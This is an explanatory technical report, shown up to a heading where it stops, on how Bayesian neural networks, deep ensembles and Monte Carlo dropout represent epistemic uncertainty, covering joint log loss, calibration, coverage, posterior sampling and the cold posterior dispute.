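# Epistemic neural networks (epinets) compared with dropout and Bayesian neural networks as ways to represent what a model does not know

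## What it means for a neural network not to know, and how that is measured

An epistemic neural network takes a random input as well as its ordinary one, so the spread of its outputs can show how uncertain a prediction is. *Epistemic Neural Networks*, a 2021 DeepMind paper by Osband, Wen and colleagues, introduced the idea and one design for it, the epinet, a small network that engineers add to an existing larger one. Two older methods, Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout, also express uncertainty through a range of predictions for the same input, whereas an ordinary network gives only one.

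A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs fit a collection of examples, and from then on the same input gives the same output. In regression, where the target is a quantity such as a temperature, the output is usually one number, with nothing attached to show how far off it might be. In classification the network computes a score $f_y(x)$ for each possible label $y$ of an input $x$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

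$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp f_y(x)}{\sum_{y'}\exp f_{y'}(x)}$$

In a sense, a probability expresses uncertainty, but a probability of 0.5 can arise for two different reasons.

### Noise and missing data

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has not yet learned, and more data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains even with more data of the same kind. As *JUCAL* (2026) explains, someone who knew the exact distribution of labels for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about that input, even if several labels were possible.

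*An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) shows both kinds of uncertainty in one plot of a curve fitted to noisy measurements, with a shaded band around it. In one stretch, the measurements scatter widely, and the band stays wide however many points one adds. In another, the band is wide only because there are no measurements to constrain the curve, and new points would narrow it. Someone deciding whether to pay for more data needs to know which stretch an input lies in, and can't tell from the width of the band alone.

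Osband and colleagues make the same point about classification with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network predicts which label a randomly chosen person would give the drawing, and it assigns each label a probability of 0.5. People may be evenly split, or they may all agree on a label that the network has had too few examples to learn.

The two cases come apart as soon as one asks about two people's labels at once. A marginal prediction is the set of probabilities that a model gives for the label of one input. A joint prediction gives a probability to every combination of labels for several inputs, or, as here, for the same input labelled several times. These are the joint predictions of two models with the same 50/50 marginal prediction:

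| First label, second label | Model that attributes the doubt to noise | Model that attributes the doubt to missing data |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the noise model, the second label is still equally likely to be either class after the first is known, whereas in the missing-data model the first label determines the second.

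Log loss turns this difference into a score. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so lower is better. For one label it is $-\ln p(y\mid x)$, and for a combination of $\tau$ labels it is

$$-\ln \hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)$$

On a single label, both models have a loss of $-\ln 0.5=\ln 2$, about 0.69, whichever label turns up, so scoring one label at a time cannot distinguish them. Suppose two people label the drawing and their labels match. The noise model gave that pair a probability of 0.25, so its loss is $\ln 4$, about 1.39, while the missing-data model gave it 0.5, so its loss is $\ln 2$. If ten labels match, the noise model's loss rises to $10\ln 2$, about 6.93, because it gave that outcome a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, while the missing-data model's loss is still $\ln 2$.

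Joint log loss favours whichever model correctly represents the source of the doubt. If two people disagree, the missing-data model has given that outcome a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, while the noise model again scores $\ln 4$. If people do split evenly and independently, ten labels will all match only about once in 500 trials. The argument also holds for uneven odds. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) describe two models of a coin that both give tails a probability of 1/3. One treats the coin as biased, and the other allows a 1/3 chance that the coin only ever lands tails. For five tails in a row, the first gives a probability of 1/243 and the second still gives 1/3. They also argue that many decisions depend on joint predictions of this kind.

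An ordinary network can only multiply its marginal probabilities together, and for the drawing that always produces the noise model's column, whatever the true cause of the doubt. Escaping this takes a method that yields many different predictions for the same input. Write $p_m$ for the probabilities in the $m$-th of $M$ such samples. The joint prediction is then

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p_m(y_t\mid x_t)$$

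The result depends on whether the probabilities are multiplied before or after averaging across samples. Suppose half the samples give "rabbit" a probability of 1 and half give it 0. Multiplying within each sample and then averaging gives the missing-data column. Averaging first gives 0.5, and multiplying after that gives the noise column. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes epistemic uncertainty in a single averaged prediction as "averaged out".

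The cleanest test needs several independent labels for the same input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024), which presents a way to separate the two uncertainties with guarantees, names this requirement as its main limitation. Crowd-sourcing can provide these labels, but many datasets have only one per item. Osband and colleagues note that the reasoning extends to joint predictions over different inputs.

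Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between the two kinds of uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a case almost identical to the missing-data model above, in which the only candidates left are a probability of 0 and a probability of 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if defined by disagreement, since the two candidates could not differ more, but close to zero if defined by the number of models still possible, since only two remain. If it is defined by distance from the training data, the answer depends on that distance. Henning adds that the line moves with what one measures, since a coin toss is pure chance until somebody records how the coin was thrown, after which predicting it becomes a matter of learning the physics. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) write in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement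 with Posterior Risk* that no definition is universally accepted. Bayesian networks, dropout and epinets all fit most naturally with the definition by disagreement, because their users read epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among samples.

### Calibration error

Log loss judges each outcome separately. Calibration concerns long-run frequencies: among all the days on which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70%. The usual measure for classifiers is the expected calibration error. One sorts the $n$ test predictions into $K$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_K$ by the probability of the top-ranked label, and in each bin compares the average of that probability (the confidence) with the share of predictions that were right (the accuracy):

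$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k)-\text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, sorts nine predictions into five equal-width bins, two of which stay empty. Two predictions fall between 0.4 and 0.6, with average confidence 0.545 and accuracy 0.5. Four fall between 0.6 and 0.8, with average confidence 0.6875 and accuracy 0.75. The last three lie above 0.8, with average confidence 0.867 and accuracy 0.667. Weighting the three gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives a calibration error of about 0.104. The model was underconfident in the 0.6 to 0.8 bin and overconfident in the other two, but the error doesn't show this because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap.

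Calibration error also changes with the number of bins, and it uses only the highest probability in each prediction. A model with no skill can still have zero calibration error if, for example, seven animals in ten are cats and it gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 for every picture. The more serious limit for this report is that calibration error is calculated one label at a time. The two models of the rabbit-or-duck drawing get the same calibration error on any test set, for the same reason that they get the same marginal log loss.

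### Bands, coverage and sharpness

In regression the natural way to show uncertainty is a band around the predicted curve. A method that gives varied outputs supplies one directly. Run it $M$ times on the same input $x$, collect the outputs $u_1(x),\dots,u_M(x)$, and compute their mean and variance:

$$\mu(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}u_m(x),\qquad \sigma^2(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(u_m(x)-\mu(x)\bigr)^2$$

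At each input $x$, the band runs from $\mu(x)-2\sigma(x)$ to $\mu(x)+2\sigma(x)$. If four runs give 9, 9, 11 and 11, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 1, and the band goes from 8 to 12. Four runs are enough only for an illustration. *E-PINNs* (Nair, Jacob and colleagues, 2025), which adapted epinets to physics problems, used 10,000 runs for dropout and 15,000 samples for a Bayesian network. The band extends two standard deviations each way because a normal distribution has about 95% of its probability within that distance of its mean. If the outputs follow some other distribution, the band may contain more or less than 95% of the probability.

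If each sample comes with its own estimate of the noise, the total variance is the variance of the samples' means, which expresses epistemic uncertainty, plus the average of their noise variances, which expresses aleatoric uncertainty. A band based on this total variance predicts where a new measurement will fall. A band based on the means alone estimates where the true underlying curve lies, so it will look too narrow when checked against noisy measurements. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) shows that good predictive uncertainty on a test set does not guarantee correct intervals for the underlying function. For example, an inflated noise estimate can make up for an epistemic estimate that is too small.

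Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the band. Sharpness is the band's average width, and a narrower band is a sharper one. For $N$ test points with true values $y_i$,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\bigl\{|y_i-\mu(x_i)|\le 2\sigma(x_i)\bigr\},\qquad \text{average width}=\frac{4}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(x_i)$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

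Suppose a nominal 95% band contains 84 of 100 true values. The band is too narrow, and the model is overconfident. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard error of a measured coverage $c$ is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/N}$, a formula that *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches* (2026) applies to tests of this sort. For $c=0.95$ and 100 points it comes to about 0.022, which puts 0.84 five standard errors short of the target. (The formula assumes independent test points. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve tend to fall inside or outside the band together, so a test along one curve carries less information than its number of points suggests.)

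Suppose instead that the band contains all 100. A correct 95% band would do that less than once in a hundred tests, so the model may well be underconfident. Coverage can't show how underconfident, because a band slightly too wide and a band ten times too wide both score 1.00. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone can raise coverage as far as they like by widening the band. Width therefore has to be considered alongside coverage. Some measures combine the two. The coverage width-based criterion, for example, equals the normalised width when coverage reaches its target and applies a steep penalty when it falls short. Wibbeke and colleagues found it one of the two most dependable measures they tested. They also found that measures of regression calibration often give conflicting assessments of the same result,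 so a researcher could choose the most flattering one.

### What average coverage can hide

Coverage is an average over the test set, so even bands with the right coverage and a reasonable width may contain the truth too rarely for some inputs. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this marginal coverage with conditional coverage, which requires the band to contain the truth at the stated rate for each input. No method can guarantee conditional coverage without strong assumptions about the data.

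Coverage within a group of inputs can be much lower than coverage overall. If a band misses a share $\alpha$ of all true values and a group makes up a share $\pi$ of the test set, the group's coverage is lowest when all the misses fall in it. *SAGE-CP* (2026) states the resulting lower bound as $1-\alpha/\pi$, or zero if that is negative. With 95% coverage overall, a group holding a tenth of the inputs may have coverage of only 50%, and a group holding a twentieth may have none.

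The same problem appears in milder form in real data. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses, using bands meant to cover 90% of outcomes on average. Coverage was 83% among patients with a high score on a scale of dementia severity. The average shortfall was 6.1 percentage points across the subgroups at high clinical risk. It was zero across groups defined by sex, age, education and race, although coverage for people aged 80 and over was about 5 points short.

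One check is to compute coverage separately for each region or group, but this requires enough test points in each and a sensible choice of groups. Braun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict, from the input alone, whether the true value will fall inside the band. If the classifier predicts better on fresh data than always giving a 95% chance, the band is more reliable for some inputs than for others.

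A band that represents epistemic uncertainty should be widest where data are missing, so it matters where the true values fall outside it. In one test, Nair and colleagues fitted a Bayesian neural network to 32 noisy measurements of a known curve on the range −1 to 1, all taken between −0.8 and 0.8. Its nominal 95% band had coverage of 0.84, and the curve left the band near both ends. The unmeasured strips at the ends make up a fifth of the range. If the test points were evenly spaced and all the misses lay in those strips, the band contained the curve at only about one in five points there.

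## Bayesian neural networks and the case for a distribution over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. The argument for it rests on probability theory, which prescribes how a belief should change when data arrive. Many settings of the weights usually fit a training set about equally well, and ordinary training finds only one of them. Bayesian inference gives every setting a probability based on how plausible it is after seeing the data. Epistemic uncertainty is then measured by how much the predictions of the plausible settings differ.

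The calculation begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights $w$ that someone chooses before looking at the data. The likelihood $p(\mathcal D\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training data $\mathcal D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal D)},\qquad p(\mathcal D)=\int p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

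The prediction for a new input $x$ is then an average over all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw$$

A Bayesian neural network makes a joint prediction by multiplying the probabilities of the separate labels inside the integral over the weights. The joint prediction can therefore show whether uncertainty about the rabbit-or-duck drawing comes from noise or missing data.

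Ordinary training is often already partly Bayesian. Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) points out that this amounts to placing a Gaussian prior on the weights. Training with this prior keeps only the most probable weights and discards the rest of the posterior.

Averaging over the posterior should also improve the predictions themselves. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to expect this, although its own experiments found the opposite. For several simpler models, statisticians have proved that such averaging can beat the usual single estimates, in some cases even when the model is wrong. Averages had also been more robust in classical statistics, and averaging the predictions of separately trained networks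 was working well in deep learning.

### The exact answer for one weight

The smallest possible case has one unknown weight $w$ and the prediction $wx$. Let every input equal 1, so that each measurement is $w$ plus noise, and let the prior on $w$ have mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise have variance 1. No approximation is necessary here. For linear models with any number of weights, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, give the posterior covariance as

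$$\Sigma=\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X+\alpha I\Bigr)^{-1}$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $1/\alpha$ is the prior variance. With $N$ inputs that all equal 1, $X^\top X$ is simply $N$, so

$$\operatorname{var}(w\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{1}{N+1},\qquad \operatorname{mean}(w\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

| Measurements | Standard deviation of the weight | Standard deviation of a new measurement |
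|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.414 |
| 9 | 0.316 | 1.049 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 1.005 |

The middle column is the epistemic uncertainty, which falls towards zero. The last column includes the noise and never falls below 1. Both depend only on the number of measurements, not on their values.

These figures are correct if the prior and the noise level are correct. Suppose the true weight is 10, far outside the range the prior makes likely, and nine measurements average 10. The posterior mean is then 9 and its standard deviation 0.316, so the true weight is more than three standard deviations from the mean and the model is badly overconfident. After 99 measurements with the same average, the mean is 9.9 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the true weight is one standard deviation away. Enough data will outweigh a bad prior, but the prior's error remains wherever data are missing.

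### Sampling from the posterior

A real network has no such formula, because $p(\mathcal D)$ is an integral over every possible setting of perhaps millions of weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing this integral. It builds a chain that moves between settings of the weights by comparing them, and each comparison needs only the product $p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)$. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited networks' predictions then replaces the predictive integral.

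Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most faithful version in common use. Its first statistical application was to neural networks, as Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, recounts. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape of height

$$U(w)=-\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)-\log p(w)$$

so that plausible weights lie in the valleys. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a random momentum for every weight.
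2. Simulate the particle's motion for many short steps, in which the slope of $U$ changes the momentum and the momentum changes the weights.
3. Add up potential and kinetic energy before and after. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1,\exp(H_{\text{before}}-H_{\text{after}}))$, where $H$ is the total energy, and otherwise stay at the old ones.

Exact motion would conserve energy, so every proposal would be accepted. Simulating the motion in finite steps introduces errors, which the final accept-or-reject test corrects. *Deep Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2019) explains that the proposals can land far from the starting point and still have a high chance of acceptance.

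The method takes a lot of computation because each short step requires the slope of $U$ over the entire training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it at full scale on 512 of Google's TPU chips. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, each sample took 70,248 steps, and the whole run needed as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training through the data. They presented the method as a way to study the posterior and called it impractical for most applications.

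Even then, nobody can be certain that a chain has reached the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared separate chains using a standard diagnostic and found that they agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 and 98% for IMDB, a set of film reviews that the network classifies as positive or negative. Some of the weights clearly differed between chains, but this matters less when the aim is to predict.

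Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo cuts the cost by estimating the slope from a small random batch of examples. Wenzel and colleagues used this update for the momentum $m$ and the weights (leaving out a rescaling that improves accuracy):

$$m\leftarrow(1-h\gamma)\,m-h\,\nabla\tilde U(w)+\sqrt{2\gamma hT}\,R,\qquad w\leftarrow w+h\,m$$

Here $h$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is a friction constant, $\nabla\tilde U$ is the slope estimated from the batch, and $R$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The temperature $T$ is 1 for the true posterior. At $T=0$ the noise disappears and, with a constant step size, the update becomes ordinary gradient descent with momentum. The sampler is therefore close to normal training, but with enough noise to keep the weights moving through the posterior instead of settling at one point.

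This shortcut introduces two errors. The batch adds extra noise, and the method usually omits the accept-or-reject test that would correct the errors from finite steps. Wenzel and colleagues reduced both errors by shrinking the step size in repeated cycles and saving one network at the end of each cycle, when the simulation was most accurate. They represented their image classifier's posterior with 27 saved networks.

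### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It starts from a family of simple distributions $q(w\mid\theta)$ and adjusts $\theta$ until $q$ is as close as possible to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\mathbb E_q[\log q-\log p]$. The best-known version for networks is Bayes by Backprop, from Blundell and colleagues, which minimises

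$$\mathcal F(\theta)=\text{KL}\bigl[q(w\mid\theta)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr]-\mathbb E_{q(w\mid\theta)}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\bigr]$$

The first term penalises moving away from the prior, and the second rewards a good fit to the data. Minimising $\mathcal F$ also minimises the divergence from the posterior, since the two differ only by a constant.

Each weight has its own Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma=\log(1+e^{\rho})$, which keeps $\sigma$ positive. At every training step, the algorithm draws standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, sets $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, computes the usual gradients for that $w$, and uses them to update $\mu$ and $\rho$. This doubles the number of learned parameters but otherwise resembles normal training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that variational inference needed about a hundredth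 of the operations of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and that the gap grew with the number of weights.

In the one-weight example this method finds the exact answer, because the posterior is itself a Gaussian. Difficulties start with two weights. Suppose that both inputs always equal 1, so each measurement is $w_1+w_2$ plus noise, with the same prior and noise variances as before. The data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. The posterior is a long, thin ridge along which one weight rises as the other falls. Mean-field variational inference, the usual kind, treats the weights as independent and has no means of representing a slanted ridge. Its objective heavily penalises any probability placed where the posterior has almost none, so the best fit is a small blob inside the ridge. After nine measurements the standard deviations are:

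| Quantity | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Either weight alone | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Prediction at inputs (1, 1), as in training | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Prediction at inputs (1, −1), never seen | 1.41 | 0.45 |

Mean-field inference has a reputation for understating variance, and the first row shows why. Its predictions, however, are overconfident only on unfamiliar inputs and are underconfident on familiar ones. Odgers and colleagues prove that, for linear models whose prior has the same variance in every direction, the mean-field variance of the predictions, averaged over the training inputs, is never smaller than the exact variance. It can be far larger. With 1,024 weights and all the data along a single line, their mean-field predictions were almost as uncertain as before the model had seen any data.

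There is less evidence for actual neural networks. Odgers and colleagues fitted two networks to a one-dimensional wave, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider bands around the data than the one with 16.

### Deep ensembles as approximate posteriors

To build a deep ensemble, an engineer trains several copies of a network from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. Although this involves no explicit posterior, Osband and colleagues count ensembles as Bayesian neural networks, with each copy standing for one sample from an approximate posterior. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), however, calls the deep ensemble "hardly accepted as a Bayesian method".

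In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) proved that each copy in an ensemble ends in a local minimum of the training loss. The probability of ending in a given minimum depends on how often the random starting weights fall in its catchment area, not on the posterior. Copies in an ordinary ensemble therefore disagree because they end in different minima. In the one-weight example, the squared error has only one minimum, so every copy arrives at the average of the measurements. The ensemble's spread is zero after both nine and 99 measurements, while the exact posterior's spread is 0.316 and 0.1 respectively.

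*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) takes the opposite view. Suppose a prior puts all its probability on weights that fit the training data equally well. The likelihood is then the same for all of them, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. If we also choose the prior that best fits the data, it puts all its probability on the best-fitting weights, and a fully trained ensemble is such a distribution. The proof holds if every copy reaches the best possible fit. However, a prior chosen from the data doesn't describe what anyone believed before seeing them, and in the one-weight example it shrinks to a single point. The result therefore describes ensembles in Bayesian terms but gives no reason to trust the size of their spread.

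In practice, ensembles come closer to the posterior than the theory suggests. Izmailov and colleagues used their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run on CIFAR-10 as a reference and measured how closely methods that need less compute matched its predictions. The distance in the last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between a method's class probabilities and the reference's, averaged over test images.

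| Method | Accuracy | Same top label as reference | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Basic stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Closest stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| One Hamiltonian chain against the others | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |

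The ensemble was closer to the reference than mean-field inference was, and everyone accepts mean-field inference as Bayesian. But these figures all compare averaged predictions for one image at a time, so they don't show whether the ensemble's members disagree with one another the way posterior samples do.

Making ensembles more principled has brought little benefit so far. Wild and colleagues built versions that do converge to a well-defined distribution, but no version consistently performed best across eight regression datasets. They attribute this to there being far more minima than networks in an ensemble, so the networks mostly end up in separate minima and stay there, regardless of the version.

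### Priors that nobody can interpret

Choosing a prior that expresses a real belief is much harder for one weight among millions than for the slope of a line. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to the surplus of weights in modern networks, which obscures how a distribution over weights relates to the data.

Wenzel and colleagues examined the usual prior, an independent standard Gaussian for each weight, by drawing image classifiers from it and applying them to the CIFAR-10 photographs. A typical classifier assigned nearly all the images to the same few classes. The prior therefore favoured functions that no one would deliberately choose, even though it looked neutral.

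In reply, Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of prior makes little difference to performance. A wide range of prior variances worked well, and every one they tried outperformed a single trained network. On the film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies of 86.3%, 86.6% and 86.9%. They concluded that a network's architecture affects which functions are plausible beforehand more than the distribution over its weights does.

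This is a good answer for accuracy on familiar inputs, but a weaker one for uncertainty. Where data are missing, the posterior stays close to the prior, as in the first row of the one-weight table, so the prior sets the width of the band. Test scores on familiar inputs can't show whether that width is sensible.

### The cold posterior dispute

The most damaging objection came from an experiment. One can sharpen a posterior artificially by raising it to a power:

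$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal D)\propto\bigl(p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

A temperature $T$ below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is narrower than the one Bayes' rule gives. In the one-weight example, the variance becomes $T/(N+1)$. At $T=0.1$, nine measurements give a standard deviation of 0.1, which the exact posterior would reach after 99 measurements. If the prior and likelihood are right and the posterior is exact, cooling should make predictions worse on average.

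Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling the posterior, by setting its temperature $T$ below 1, improved predictions. They used stochastic-gradient sampling on two networks, a 20-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10 and a text classifier for film reviews. At $T=1$, both did worse than a single network with ordinary training. The image classifier improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1 and still beat the single network at 0.0001. The text classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier papers had also used cooled posteriors, in at least one case because of a programming mistake.

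The team then looked for a fault in the procedure. On small networks with artificial data, where $T=1$ is correct by construction, their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and $T=1$ performed best. Changing the batch size or the prior variance did not remove the effect for the image classifier. They suspected the prior but couldn't confirm that it was the cause, and they questioned whether more accurate approximations were worth pursuing if the posterior itself predicted badly.

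A year later, Izmailov and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. At $T=1$, their posterior beat an ensemble of 50 networks in accuracy and log loss on CIFAR-10, but not on corrupted images. On the film reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log loss of all the temperatures they tried, while colder posteriors had slightly lower calibration error.

They traced the earlier result to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture. When they reran the original code without it, the cold effect disappeared. Augmentation gives the network more varied data than the likelihood accounts for, so a somewhat sharper posterior may be reasonable.

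Data augmentation could explain the result for photographs but not for film reviews, because the text classifier of Wenzel and colleagues used no augmentation and still performed best at a temperature below 1. The later experiment on the same kind of network used a different sampler and a prior with a variance of 1/40 instead of 1. Either change could explain the different result.

Researchers have recently proposed more causes of the cold posterior effect but have not agreed on one. The 2026 paper on Dirichlet priors cites a 2022 finding that removing data augmentation does not remove the effect in every model. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports the effect in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and has few data at first. Colder posteriors were associated with higher scores across five temperatures on a set of simplified Atari games.

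Odgers and colleagues show that poor approximation can produce the effect even with a correct prior and likelihood and no data augmentation. Mean-field inference overstates the uncertainty on familiar inputs, and cooling corrects this. In the two-weight example, a temperature of about 0.53 makes the mean-field prediction at (1, 1) exactly right, but it lowers the standard deviation at (1, −1) from 0.45 to 0.32, when the correct value is 1.41. Choosing the temperature by test performance on familiar data may therefore make the model more overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. This explanation applies to mean-field inference, but the original experiment used sampling.

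The cold posterior effect occurs in several settings, but a faulty prior, an inaccurate likelihood or a crude approximation can each cause it, so it does not show that exact Bayesian averaging fails.

### Sampling at scale in 2025 and 2026

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) dispute the objection that sampling is too slow. They argue in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* that it now takes about as long as ordinary training, provided each chain starts from a trained network. Older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. In one small regression test, a deep ensemble needed 35 members to match a single chain, and took longer. Sommer and Rügamer develop such samplers themselves, and most of the comparisons they collect come from papers that propose them.

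In those comparisons, the largest network in which researchers sampled every weight is an image classifier with 73 million weights. Its log loss was 0.31 with sampling, compared with 0.56 for an averaged-weights baseline. In Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, the researchers sampled only 218 million. The model became better at recognising unfamiliar text, but its loss on English text rose from 4.20 to 4.40. Most users still cannot sample all the weights of a model that size, and Sommer and Rügamer recommend sampling a small part and leaving the rest fixed.

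The gains from simpler approximations can be modest. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested several methods on networks that make predictions from tables of data. On tables of the sizes used in training, deep ensembles improved the average log probability of the correct answers by 1.7 to 3.1% over their individual members. A variational method improved it by 0.2 to 2.5% over a single network with the average weights, and the gain shrank as the networks grew.

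The computation needed for prediction is now the harder problem. Every sample from the posterior is a complete set of weights, which the user must store and run on each new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a modern sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as long to run as an ordinary one, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set after training, but consider doing this well an open problem.

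## Monte Carlo dropout and the case for a cheap approximation

Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions from one stored set of weights by switching off random parts of the network on each run. It therefore needs less memory than sampled Bayesian networks, which store a complete network for every sample. Many networks already used dropout for another purpose. Researchers disagree about whether its randomness measures what a network has not learned.

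### Dropout in training and in prediction

Researchers proposed dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training examples. For each example, the training program sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and updates the weights of the remaining network. Because any unit may be missing, the network learns to distribute its computation over many units instead of depending on particular combinations. For prediction, engineers normally turn dropout off and multiply the weights by $1-p$ to compensate for the extra active units. With dropout off, the same input always gives the same output.

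Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on:

1. Train a network with dropout and weight decay as usual.
2. For a new input $x$, switch off a random set of units and record the output $u_1(x)$.
3. Repeat with fresh random sets until there are $M$ outputs.
4. Use the mean of the outputs as the prediction, and their variance plus the noise variance as its uncertainty.

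$$\operatorname{var}(y\mid x)\approx\frac1\tau+\sigma^2(x)$$

Here $1/\tau$ is the noise variance and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the outputs. If both are 1 and the mean is 10, the total variance is 2, and the band for a new measurement runs from about 7.2 to 12.8. For classification, one averages the softmax probabilities instead. A joint prediction also requires dropping the same units for every input within a run.

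Monte Carlo dropout is practical because it needs no new architecture. A conference poster, *What my deep model doesnt know* (2015), implements it in a few lines of Python that run the network ten times. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs to draw their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. The runs can be done in parallel, and a network already trained with dropout needs no retraining. Averaging the runs also made predictions slightly more accurate. The poster reports that error rates on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell for three networks, from 10.43% to 10.27%, from 9.37% to 9.32%, and from 7.95% to 7.71%.

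### The variational argument

Gal and Ghahramani argued that dropout training is a form of variational inference, in which one fits a simple distribution $q$ to the posterior. Their $q$ consists of a learned matrix $M_i$ for each layer $i$, with random columns set to zero:

$$W_i=M_i\,\operatorname{diag}(z_i),\qquad z_{ij}=\begin{cases}0&\text{with probability }p\\1&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}$$

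The quantity to minimise is the same as in Bayes by Backprop: the divergence of $q$ from the prior, plus a term that measures the fit to the data. Drawing one random set of units for each training example gives an unbiased estimate of the fit term, and this estimate is the ordinary dropout loss. The divergence is approximately a penalty on the squared weights, which is weight decay. The two objectives match if the weight decay $\lambda$ satisfies

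$$\lambda=\frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\tau}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $1/l^2$ is the prior variance of a weight. On this argument, anyone who trains with dropout and suitable weight decay has already fitted an approximate posterior. Gal and Ghahramani described the target as the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered model that assigns probabilities to functions.

The approximation is crude because, for a single weight, $q$ allows only two values, zero with probability $p$ and the fitted value with probability $1-p$, whereas the exact posterior in the one-weight example is a bell curve that narrows with more measurements.

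### The first tests

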